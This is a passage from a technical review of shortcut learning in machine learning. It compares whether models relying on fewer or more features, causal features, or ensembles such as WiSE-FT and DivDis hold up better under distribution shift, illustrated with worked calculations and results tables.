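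Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a simple explanation that doesn't require reliance on the remaining shortcut to grow at all. In Alavi's linear model, every cue adds its strength to the score when it points to the correct class and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. The answer is correct if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself has strength 1, the background 1.5 and the object 0.8:

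| Image | Both shortcuts in use | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Only the object misleads | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Both mislead | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Removing the object makes the model wrong whenever the background misleads. The weight on the background hasn't changed, but the car can't outweigh it without the object. Li and colleagues measure dependence on a cue in UrbanCars by the accuracy lost when that cue alone misleads, so their measure can also rise because the model has lost another cue that helped offset it. Removing the background instead also leaves the model with two cues, but this model is robust because it gets every row right.

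Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst group never falls as a designer removes more shortcuts, though individual groups can do worse. Deep networks trained on real and synthetic images showed the same pattern. The proof assumes that the designer edits every training image. In simulations where the designer edited half the images, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model kept some weight on the shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model can pass the usual tests, which check whether it avoids known shortcuts, by using an unknown one.

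### Networks with fewer working parts and fewer shortcuts

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks that depend on a few neurons were less prone to shortcuts, the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts came from concentrated reliance in general. They trained networks at many learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and tested them on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They also measured compressibility by removing 10% to 90% of the neurons or filters and recording how much of the test accuracy remained.

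Raising the learning rate generally made networks both more accurate without the shortcut and easier to compress, until training broke down. This held for several architectures on coloured digits, pairs of digits, and digits combined with photographs, and for a larger model on CelebA. Large learning rates improved both at once at least as well as the alternatives, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, and adding such penalties could help further.

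The proposed mechanism uses the same loss function as gradient starvation. Early in training, a network tends to follow the shortcut, which gives the right answer on most images and the wrong one on the exceptions. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly. Suppose 10 of 100 images are exceptions, and the scores give m = −1 on those and m = 1 on the rest. The exceptions then account for 32% of the total loss. If the scores grow to −5 and 5, the exceptions account for 99%, so the next large update comes mainly from them. In the experiments, the networks in which exceptions reached the largest share of the loss during training also tended to have the highest accuracy without the shortcut.

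This mechanism needs exceptions, like the switch that Marty and colleagues predict. The learning rate may also cause both compressibility and resistance to shortcuts, so the result is not evidence that compressibility itself prevents shortcuts. But it does show that fewer working neurons don't always mean more shortcuts. Whether such networks resist adversarial attacks is a separate question. There is a similar pattern in which parts of the input the networks use. On CIFAR, a set of small photographs, networks trained at high learning rates relied less on backgrounds, and their attributions were more concentrated, with more weight on the object's outline.

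### Too few features or the wrong ones?

The two versions of shiftMNIST show why counting features can mislead. The shortcut is a single pixel in one version and a texture behind the whole digit in the other, which a network may read from hundreds of pixels. Accuracy collapsed in both. Spreading reliance over many pixels doesn't help when they all carry the same cue.

Counting cues instead of pixels is better but still not enough. Marty and colleagues' robust networks used one cue, the digit's shape, while the fragile ones combined colour with a watermark. In Alavi's model, a classifier gets every group right if

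strength of the core features > total strength of the shortcuts still in use

where core features are those that remain valid when the data change. The number of features doesn't appear in this condition. For a model trained on plenty of noisy data, a cue that is right with probability p in training has strength log(p/(1 − p)), so independent cues multiply their odds. A cue that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. With one such shortcut, the core feature must be right more than 95% of the time to outvote it when it misleads. With two, as in UrbanCars, the core feature needs odds above 361 to 1, or about 99.7%, and with three it needs about 99.99%. Each added shortcut spreads the model's reliance further and makes it easier to break. Adding a second core feature also spreads reliance, but has the opposite effect.

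This explains why spectral decoupling and last-layer retraining can both work. The first adds weight to a good feature without removing the bad one, and the second can move weight from bad features to good ones. A designer who can't tell which features are good may still want to use several, or to average models that rely on different shortcuts, as a hedge against choosing badly.

Training data alone can't determine which features are good. Alavi cites a result that two causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable, so somebody has to supply that knowledge. A radiologist knows that a metal token isn't a sign of pneumonia, but can apply that knowledge only after discovering that the network uses the token. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment showed that a network's reliance on few features doesn't guarantee this discovery.

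## When the data change, is it safer to use fewer features or more?

A short calculation shows when relying on several features protects a model. Suppose that after a distribution shift a feature points to the wrong answer in 20% of cases. A model that relies on this feature alone fails in 20% of cases. A model that takes a majority vote among five such features fails only when at least three of them mislead at once. If they mislead independently, the probability of this is

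10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Features that vote | How they mislead | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One, misleading 20% of the time | – | 20% |
| Five, each misleading 20% of the time | Independently | 5.8% |
| The same five | All together | 20% |
| The same five | Together in half of all cases, independently in the rest | 12.9% |
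| Five, each misleading 60% of the time | Independently | 68% |
| Three, each misleading 20% of the time | Independently | 10.4% |
| Those three, plus two misleading 60% of the time | Independently | 22.7% |

Taking a majority vote across features helps if they fail independently and each is right more often than wrong. Adding two bad features to three good ones can more than double the failure rate, leaving the model slightly worse than if it used one good feature alone. A single feature that misleads the model 5% of the time also does better than a vote among five that each mislead it 20% of the time. Real models weight their features instead of counting votes, but they learn the weights from training data, which may not indicate which features will become unreliable when the data change.

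The best evidence for using more features comes from tables of data about people, while the case for fewer relies more on images, simulations and theorems.

### Causal features against all features

One popular proposal is to keep only the features that cause the outcome. The argument is that smoking should raise the risk of diabetes everywhere, while the link between diabetes and a feature that is merely correlated with it may depend on local circumstances. If this were right, a short list of causes would be both easy to audit and robust to changes in the data, and the designer would not have to choose between the two.

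Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the proposal on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came with several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models in some domains and test them in others. For each task they consulted existing research and sorted the features into overlapping sets. For predicting diabetes, for example, they had 25 features:

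- Four were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status.
- Seventeen were arguably causal. These included the first four, plus features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
- Six were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them. High blood pressure is an example.

They trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees (many small trees that correct one another's errors) and neural networks. On all 16 tasks, using every feature gave the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Using every feature also led to a significantly smaller drop in accuracy between domains on 7 tasks. The causal features had a smaller drop on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

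Models with only causal features gave nearly everybody the same answer on 7 of the 16 tasks. Such models hardly rely on any feature, so these results show that the short lists contained too little information, not that a shift in the data made the models fail. A poor choice of causes doesn't explain the result either, because Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of features per task and none did significantly better than the full set, apart from a few on one task. That task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and the successful subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is clearly a cause.

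By themselves, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in familiar domains, and on two of five tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks. A feature that is fragile alone can therefore be useful in combination with others, so it is risky to discard features one by one.

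But most of the benefit may come from lengthening a very short list. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compared the same three sets on benchmark datasets, averaging over several random training settings:

| Features used | Boosted trees, familiar domains | Boosted trees, new domains | Neural network, familiar domains | Neural network, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
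| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Going from causal to arguably causal features added 6.8 points in new domains for the trees and 4.1 for the network. Adding the remaining features raised the trees' score by 0.3 points and lowered the network's by 0.5. A designer who wants a model that people can audit could probably drop those last features without losing much performance, although the arguably causal lists are still long, with more than ten features on most tasks.

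### Why the causes did not win

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that influence both the features and the outcome. A state's economic policies, for instance, may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. When a model is used in a state with different policies, the link between income and food stamps changes, even though income is a cause of receiving them. Other features may reflect the policies and so help the model adjust. In simulations with a known hidden factor, adding features that reflected it reduced the error.

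Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. They estimate how much the link between features and outcome differs across domains, and get a value of about 2 on seven of eight datasets. This can't be accurate, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. They also ask a language model to list candidate confounders, which shows only that the explanation is plausible.

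Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) criticise the original test in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three datasets where causal features did especially badly, they found that many of the supposed causes had the least stable links to the outcome. For predicting income, these included place of birth and race. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted. It is therefore not surprising that a model using every feature did better, since it had more stable features to use.

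They then simulated the opposite situation. The outcome y depends on a causal feature x and on a group of non-causal features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training s = 1. If s stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features does better, and if s flips to −1, the model with only x does better. The crossover is easy to work out when the features are independent. Let B be the variance that b·r contributes in training, and let the noise have variance 1. The average squared error is 1 + s²B for the causal model and 1 + (1 − s)²B for the full one. With B = 1:

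| Link after the shift (s) | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (half as strong) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

The full model does better as long as the non-causal features keep more than half of their original effect. But if s can be anything from −1 to 1, the causal model's error never exceeds 2, while the full model's can reach 5. The theory behind causal prediction guarantees this kind of worst-case protection, but not the best result under an ordinary, mild shift.

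Nastl and Hardt partly agree with this criticism, because they also say that their results don't contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. In practice, the features that experts choose because they are causes may not be the ones that stay stable. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue that a benchmark tests causal methods properly only if its spurious correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new data. On such benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data do not reliably do better on new data, so designers can check which kind of shift they have by comparing how models perform on both.

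Removing spurious features can do harm even without a reversal or a hidden factor. According to *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), it can lower accuracy when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, and can hurt some groups more than others. With the extra parameters, many different models fit the training data perfectly, and removing a feature changes which one training produces. The harm can occur even if the designer has balanced the data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

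### When extra features only add risk

An image model can lose accuracy because it uses information that it didn't need. Any image is a sum of patterns that range from coarse (low frequencies) to fine (high frequencies). In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) took the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and made a second version that kept only the coarser patterns. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

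Networks trained on the original photographs did badly on photographs with the fine detail filtered out. Training on the filtered photographs solved this problem, and those networks did equally well on both kinds. However, it lowered one architecture's accuracy on the original test photographs from 93.0% to 89.7%.

To see which patterns the networks used, the researchers measured how much they had to change an image in each frequency band before the answer changed. A small distance means the network is sensitive to that band. The original CIFAR-10 network was about equally sensitive to all bands, so in this case relying on many features made the model fragile. The network trained on filtered images became very insensitive to fine detail. On two other datasets, swapping the high and low frequencies before training largely swapped the sensitivities too, which suggests that these sensitivities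 come from the data and not just from the network's design.

A network can classify the photographs well from coarse patterns alone, so these could have served as a backup when the fine ones disappeared. But every original training image contained both, so training never required the network to classify from only one. The result also depends on the shift, because the filter changed exactly the features that the remedy removed. A shift that damaged the coarse patterns might have favoured a network that also used fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect that adding high-frequency noise to the training images would work as well, though with much longer training.

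Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues more broadly for leaving information out. In a simulation, Lukas gave models more and more spurious features and measured their robust accuracy, the lower of their accuracies on familiar and shifted data. When the stability of the useful signal was low (0.25), robust accuracy fell as the number of features grew. When it was high (0.8), the extra features did little harm. This matches the last row of the voting table, but the simulation did not test the effect of adding useful features.

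Lukas also re-analysed real data. One comparison used records of 68,546 stays in intensive care to predict deaths. The models' scores measure how well they rank patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Original data | Later data | Worst period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| Logistic regression with features chosen by experts | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.716 |

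Lukas judges the simpler model better because its score was more stable. But the neural network still ranked patients better in the later data, and it did better in its worst period than the simpler model did in its best. A hospital that wants the most accurate predictions would choose the network, while one that needs to know its error rate in advance might reasonably choose the simpler model. The two models also differ in much more than the number of features.

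In a second comparison, on loans, a large neural network's score fell by 0.039 as the economy changed, while an eight-feature model's score rose by 0.020. Lukas then surveyed 15 fields and found that the better approach in 13 of them matched the recommendation of a checklist, which favors simple models where conditions are unstable and data are scarce. One of the two exceptions was income prediction, where complex models held up better than simple ones when the population changed. Lukas calls the survey exploratory and chose the fields to illustrate different conditions.

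### What a sparse rule can guarantee

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for using fewer features. It starts with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green, so the puzzle is why we should expect them to stay green.

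One proposal is to prefer rules that use fewer features. Suppose a learner sees two features of each object: the time, and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the second feature. The grue version, in which the colours swap after some future date, also uses the time, so we reject it. Similarly, suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs from photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow would fit the training data as well as the sensible rule does, but the sensible rule uses less of the image.

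They then prove a guarantee. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that use at most k. The number of training cases it needs is about

C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

Here ε is the error rate we can accept, δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, d measures how flexible the rules are, and C is a constant. With high probability, every such rule that fits all the training cases will have an error of at most ε on new data, provided the features used by the learned rule or the true rule have the same distribution there as in the training data. There are at most 2k of these features, and all the others may change in any way. The number of training cases needed grows slowly with the number of features searched, because going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

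The condition on the learned rule's features is essential. The one-pixel shortcut in shiftMNIST is extremely sparse, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the learned rule uses that pixel, whose distribution has changed. A preference for few features can therefore select a shortcut. An auditor can use the theorem to choose which features to monitor. The list may be incomplete, because the auditor can read the learned rule's features but may not know the true rule's.

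Sparsity also depends on which features we start with. Goodman imagined a culture that treats grue as a basic colour. We can do the same here by replacing "emerald or sapphire" with a feature that gives the same answer until 2030 and the opposite answer afterwards. The grue rule then needs one feature and the green rule needs two. Aaronson and colleagues assume that some features are distinguished from the start. They extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, so rotating the coordinates doesn't matter, but this doesn't cover the grue feature, which is not a weighted sum of the original two.

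If no sparse rule is perfect, the guarantee becomes weaker. When the relevant features keep the same distribution, the bound on the new error is

opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any sparse rule and λ is the lowest sum of training and new error that one rule can achieve. If the best rule is wrong 15% of the time on both, the bound is 45% plus ε, which is close to guessing. This is why the theorem is compatible with the poor results for short causal lists. It favours sparse rules only where a sparse rule is nearly right.

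### Shifts in simple features and in complex ones

The number of features a model uses doesn't measure how complicated its use of each one is. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study models that add a simple function of one feature to a complex function of another. They assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the link between inputs and outcome does not. Such a shift can still do harm, since Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, prove that a model can pick up spurious features even when the training data are biased only in their inputs.

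Let J be the largest factor by which any combination of the two features becomes more common after the shift, and let K be the same factor for the complex feature alone. The standard bound multiplies the model's whole training error by J. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that is often much better:

error after shift ≤ 2 × (J × error in the simple part + K × total error)

Error here means squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. Suppose J = 100, K = 2, the total error is 0.01 and the simple part accounts for 0.0005 of it. The standard bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the new one is 2 × (100 × 0.0005 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.14. A large shift in the simple feature adds little error because the model has learned that part accurately, which takes less data for a simple function.

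In their experiments, deep networks also withstood shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. This held for artificial data, image benchmarks including Waterbirds, and a robot that learned by imitation.

The bound is useful only if the combinations that appear after the shift also appeared in training, so it need not conflict with the research on shortcuts, where networks fail because they favour the simplest cue. In shiftMNIST, training never pairs a digit with the wrong pixel, so J is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. With enough exceptions in the training data, a network can learn how much a simple feature contributes, so a shift in that feature is less likely to make it fail.

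### Choosing features before the shift is known

Designers sometimes have to choose features before they know where people will use the model. A manufacturer, for example, has to decide which sensors to build into a machine before each customer fits a model to local conditions. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which sensors the manufacturer can safely leave out.

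They represent a customer's environment by giving the training cases different weights. Each weight lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and the weights average 1. With δ = 0.2, each case counts as between 0.8 and 1.2 cases. The customer then fits a lasso, or a similar sparse classifier, to the weighted data. The manufacturer needs every sensor that at least one of these models would use. There are infinitely many possible weightings, so the method tests them all at once. The lasso leaves out a feature when its association with the remaining errors is below the penalty's strength λ. The method calculates an upper limit on that association across all the allowed weightings, and discards the sensor if even this limit is below λ.

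This guarantees that the manufacturer never discards a sensor that a customer's model would have used, although it may keep some that nobody needs. A system can also use few features in each place but many overall. If one customer's model uses sensors 1 and 3 and another's uses 2 and 4, each customer has only two sensors to audit, but the machine needs all four. The guarantee covers only covariate shifts within the chosen range, so it doesn't apply if a sensor's link to the outcome reverses or if new kinds of cases appear.

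Choosing features is easier when the designer knows something about what will change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model applied to patients with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new patients, so the designer should drop it. Another may look the same, and dropping it because it is a symptom rather than a cause would waste useful information. The designer should keep a feature if its link to the disease still holds in the new patients, whatever its causal role.

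Fewer features are safer when the shift is likely to reverse or nearly erase some features' links to the outcome, the designer knows which features those are, and the rest predict well without them. More features are safer when the links weaken but mostly survive, when the features fail for separate reasons, or when they help reveal an unmeasured factor that differs between places. If the designer can't tell which situation applies, labelled cases from the new setting can help them decide.

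Kostin and colleagues calculate how many such cases a designer needs for linear models. The designer trains one model per candidate list on plentiful old data and uses the new cases to choose between them. This works if the gap between the best list's error and the others' is larger than about

log(number of candidate lists) / number of new cases

For two lists and 100 new cases, the gap needed to reliably find the better list is about 0.007 in squared error, ignoring constant factors. Picking the list with the lowest error on the new cases may require a gap of about 0.08, so the more careful procedure proposed matters. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, which makes the choice easier when it is most important. If the gap is below the threshold, no method can reliably find the better list, but the wrong choice then loses very little accuracy, and the designer may as well take the list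 that is easier to audit.

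## Do ensembles become robust by spreading reliance?

A designer who can't tell which features will stay predictive when the data change could train several models that rely on different features and average their predictions. The ensemble depends less on any one feature than its members do, so it may be more robust. Ensembles often do lose less accuracy than single models when the data change, but it is less clear that spreading reliance is the reason, because ensembles also tend to be more accurate on familiar data.

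### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Output averaging runs every model on the input and averages their scores for each class. Weight averaging averages the models' parameters and runs the resulting single network. Linear models that use the same features give identical predictions either way, but deep networks usually don't. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from different random starting weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. Weight averaging tends to work only when the networks share part of their training, and not always then. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results for networks fine-tuned with different settings, and no success with networks from separate pretraining runs.

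Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the best-known version, WiSE-FT. They started with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions from the web, which classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it more accurate there but less accurate on five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual settings. WiSE-FT mixes the two sets of weights:

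averaged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

With α = 0.5, the averaged network did better than either of the others:

| Network | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

A weight-averaged model also takes no more compute to run than a single network, because it is one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late versions of a language model for mathematical reasoning, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem would succeed. The averaged models have to differ, though. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to gain little from averaging, because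 they stay near the same solution.

### Two wrong answers that average to a right one

Averaging two models can help when one is right and the other is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT also correctly classifies many images that both the original and the fine-tuned network get wrong.

They explain this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both then receive a picture of a brown dog on grass:

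| Features used | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score for "dog" stays high because both models use shape, while averaging halves each model's mistake. Averaging can correct two wrong models in this way only when there are at least three classes. With two classes, models that are both wrong favour the same wrong answer, so their average does too.

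Lin and colleagues counted these rescues on ImageNet and the five variants. The reverse case, in which both networks were right and the averaged one was wrong, made up about 0.5% of every dataset. Rescues were much more common, especially on the variants. The researchers subtracted the reverse cases from the rescues to allow for random effects of averaging weights. On two variants, the remaining rescues exceeded the averaged network's gain over its better member, which was 1.1 points on artistic renditions and 2.4 on photographs that an older network had misclassified. Averaging must therefore have lost some accuracy on the images that only one network got right.

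### Why more spurious features can help

In Lin and colleagues' theory, invariant features always point to the correct class. Spurious features also do so in training, but after a shift each one has a probability p of pointing to a class picked at random. So with three classes, it points to each wrong class with probability p/3. A model chooses the class that most of its features point to.

Suppose each of two models uses two invariant features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between the models. One model fails if all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, which then wins by three to two. If two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the result is a tie, which counts as half right. This gives

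accuracy of one model = 1 − 5p³/27

The ensemble has four invariant features and six spurious ones, so a wrong class needs at least five of those six to win outright. This is much less likely:

accuracy of the ensemble = 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

| p | One model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 81.5% | 95.2% |

Three-fifths of the features are spurious in both cases, so the ensemble doesn't gain by using better features. It gains because more features have to mislead in the same direction, much as in a majority vote among features that fail independently. More generally, the accuracy of a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features rises with

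t = ((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s

Combining two equally good models multiplies t by √2 if they share no features and leaves it unchanged if they use the same ones. Adding a poor model can lower t. At p = 0.9, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features has t = 1.57. Combining it with a model that has 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones reduces t to 1.42. If the second model also has one new invariant feature, t stays at roughly 1.57.

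The theory also suggests that weight averaging partly undoes the spreading. If both models use a feature, output averaging counts it twice as much as a feature that only one model uses. Weight averaging counts it four times as much, because it doubles the feature's strength in both the internal representation and the classifier. This concentrates reliance on shared features, which is useful if those are mostly invariant, as Lin and colleagues conjecture they often are. In line with this, weight averaging beat output averaging on the ImageNet variants but not on four unrelated tasks, such as recognising cars and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet had probably taught few useful features.

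### Thirty-two coloured patches

To test the theory where they could control the features, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, which adds 32 coloured patches to each image of a handwritten digit. In training, the colour of every patch identifies the digit. In testing, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. In a second dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches in an image match, so there is only one cue. The researchers trained small networks from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs:

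| Networks averaged | 32 cues, p = 0.7 | 32 cues, p = 0.8 | 32 cues, p = 0.9 | One cue, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 27.8% |

Blacking out one patch at a time showed that each network relied on its own subset of the patches and the ensemble relied on more of them. Averaging didn't help when there was only one cue, no matter how many pixels carried it.

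The networks with one cue also seem to have ignored the digit. At p = 0.8, colour still identifies the right digit in 20% + 8% = 28% of images, almost exactly the networks' accuracy. With 32 cues, each patch points to the right digit 28% of the time and to any particular wrong digit 8% of the time. The ensemble could therefore improve by pooling these weak cues, even though all were spurious.

### When the spurious features agree

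This advantage disappears if the spurious features all point to the same wrong class. Suppose the models again have two invariant and three spurious features each, but with probability p all the spurious features move together to one random class. If that class is wrong, it beats the right one by three to two in each model and by six to four in the ensemble. At p = 0.9, a single model and the ensemble are each right only 40% of the time. Real features can move together too. Photographing a dog in a desert changes the ground, the plants and the light at once, and all three may suggest a camel.

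An adversary who can choose the shift would make the spurious features agree every time, and the ensemble would always be wrong. Lin and colleagues accept that ensembles may fail in the worst case, but argue that worst-case theory is too pessimistic to explain why averaging works so well on real datasets. They therefore calculate the average accuracy over random shifts. Their result is a reason to expect an ensemble to do better under ordinary shifts, but it gives no guarantee if an adversary chooses the shift.

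### Overconfident members

A rescue also fails if one model is much more confident than the other. In the dog example, suppose the scores of the model that uses fur are k times as large. The total for "dog" is then 0.4 + 0.4k and the total for "camel" is 0.6k, so the average is right only if k is below 2.

WiSE-FT has this problem, because fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident on unfamiliar images. On the photographs that had fooled an older network, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was over 70%, but it was right only 37% of the time. Lin and colleagues reduced its confidence with label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class, for instance from 1 to 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. Averaging the resulting network with the original CLIP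 raised accuracy on the five variants from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet.

Some of this gain may come from a better fine-tuned network, since its own accuracy on the variants rose from 53.8% to 56.6%. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the ordinary fine-tuned network and reduced its share of the average. This raised accuracy to 64.1%, achieving a little over half of the gain. However, they picked the best share for each test set, so this result is probably somewhat better than a designer could achieve in practice.

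### Would one larger model do as well?

Spreading reliance across several models may be unnecessary if a single larger model is just as robust. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on image classifiers. A network's accuracy on familiar data usually predicts its accuracy on shifted data, so most networks lie close to a line when the second is plotted against the first. Only an ensemble above that line is more robust than its accuracy on familiar data would suggest. Ensembles of four networks lay on the same line as single networks, and so did ensembles that mixed architectures.

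The researchers also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on new ones. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on one small network on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on new ones.

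Abe and colleagues don't deny that differences between members help. For the Brier score, the benefit is exact:

error of the ensemble = average error of its members − disagreement among them

If the scores in the dog example are probabilities, each model's error is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Their averaged prediction has an error of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The difference, 0.18, is the average squared distance between the models' predictions and their mean. Abe and colleagues argue that a better single model can get the same benefit.

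This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' theory, in which the ensemble is equivalent to a single model using all ten features. A larger network that learned as many features should do equally well. Abe and colleagues compared predictions rather than features, so their experiments don't show whether the wider network spread its reliance in the same way. But they make it unlikely that averaging networks trained on the same data gives a special kind of robustness.

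WiSE-FT is different because its members learned from different data, while Abe and colleagues' ensembles combined networks trained on one dataset from different random starting weights. The averaged CLIP was only 0.6 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet but 8.3 points more accurate on the variants, far more than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. A designer who wants robustness to shifts would probably gain more from members with different training data than from extra copies of one model. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to neural networks and say that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

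### Forcing models to use different features

Because of simplicity bias, networks trained separately often learn the same shortcut. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a penalty for using the same features. For each training case, they computed the gradient of each model's highest score, which measures how sensitive that score is to each feature. The penalty grows when two models' gradients point in the same direction.

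They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, all of which predicted the label in training. In each test, only one of the four was still informative, and guessing would give 50%:

| Informative picture | Best of 32 ordinary networks | Best of 96 networks with the penalty | Trained with only this picture informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
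| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Object photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary networks relied on the digit. When trained with the penalty, different networks specialised in different pictures, so the best results in the table come from different networks.

Averaging such networks helped much less. On photographs of activities with unfamiliar backgrounds, the penalty raised an ensemble's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.1%. On a benchmark of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, the ensemble improved only from 82.0% to 82.5%, while the best single network improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues used test results to identify the best network, so a designer without those results would need another way to find it. They say they aim to produce a good model to select, not a better ensemble.

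*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) includes the selection step in its method, DivDis. DivDis trains one network with several heads, separate final layers that each give an answer. Every head must fit the training labels, but the heads' predictions must be statistically independent on unlabelled data from the new setting. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another uses the same features. The designer then labels a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. If all the training cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert could show which head recognises the animal.

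They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the type of bird in every training image. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Method, with two models or heads | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then selection | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

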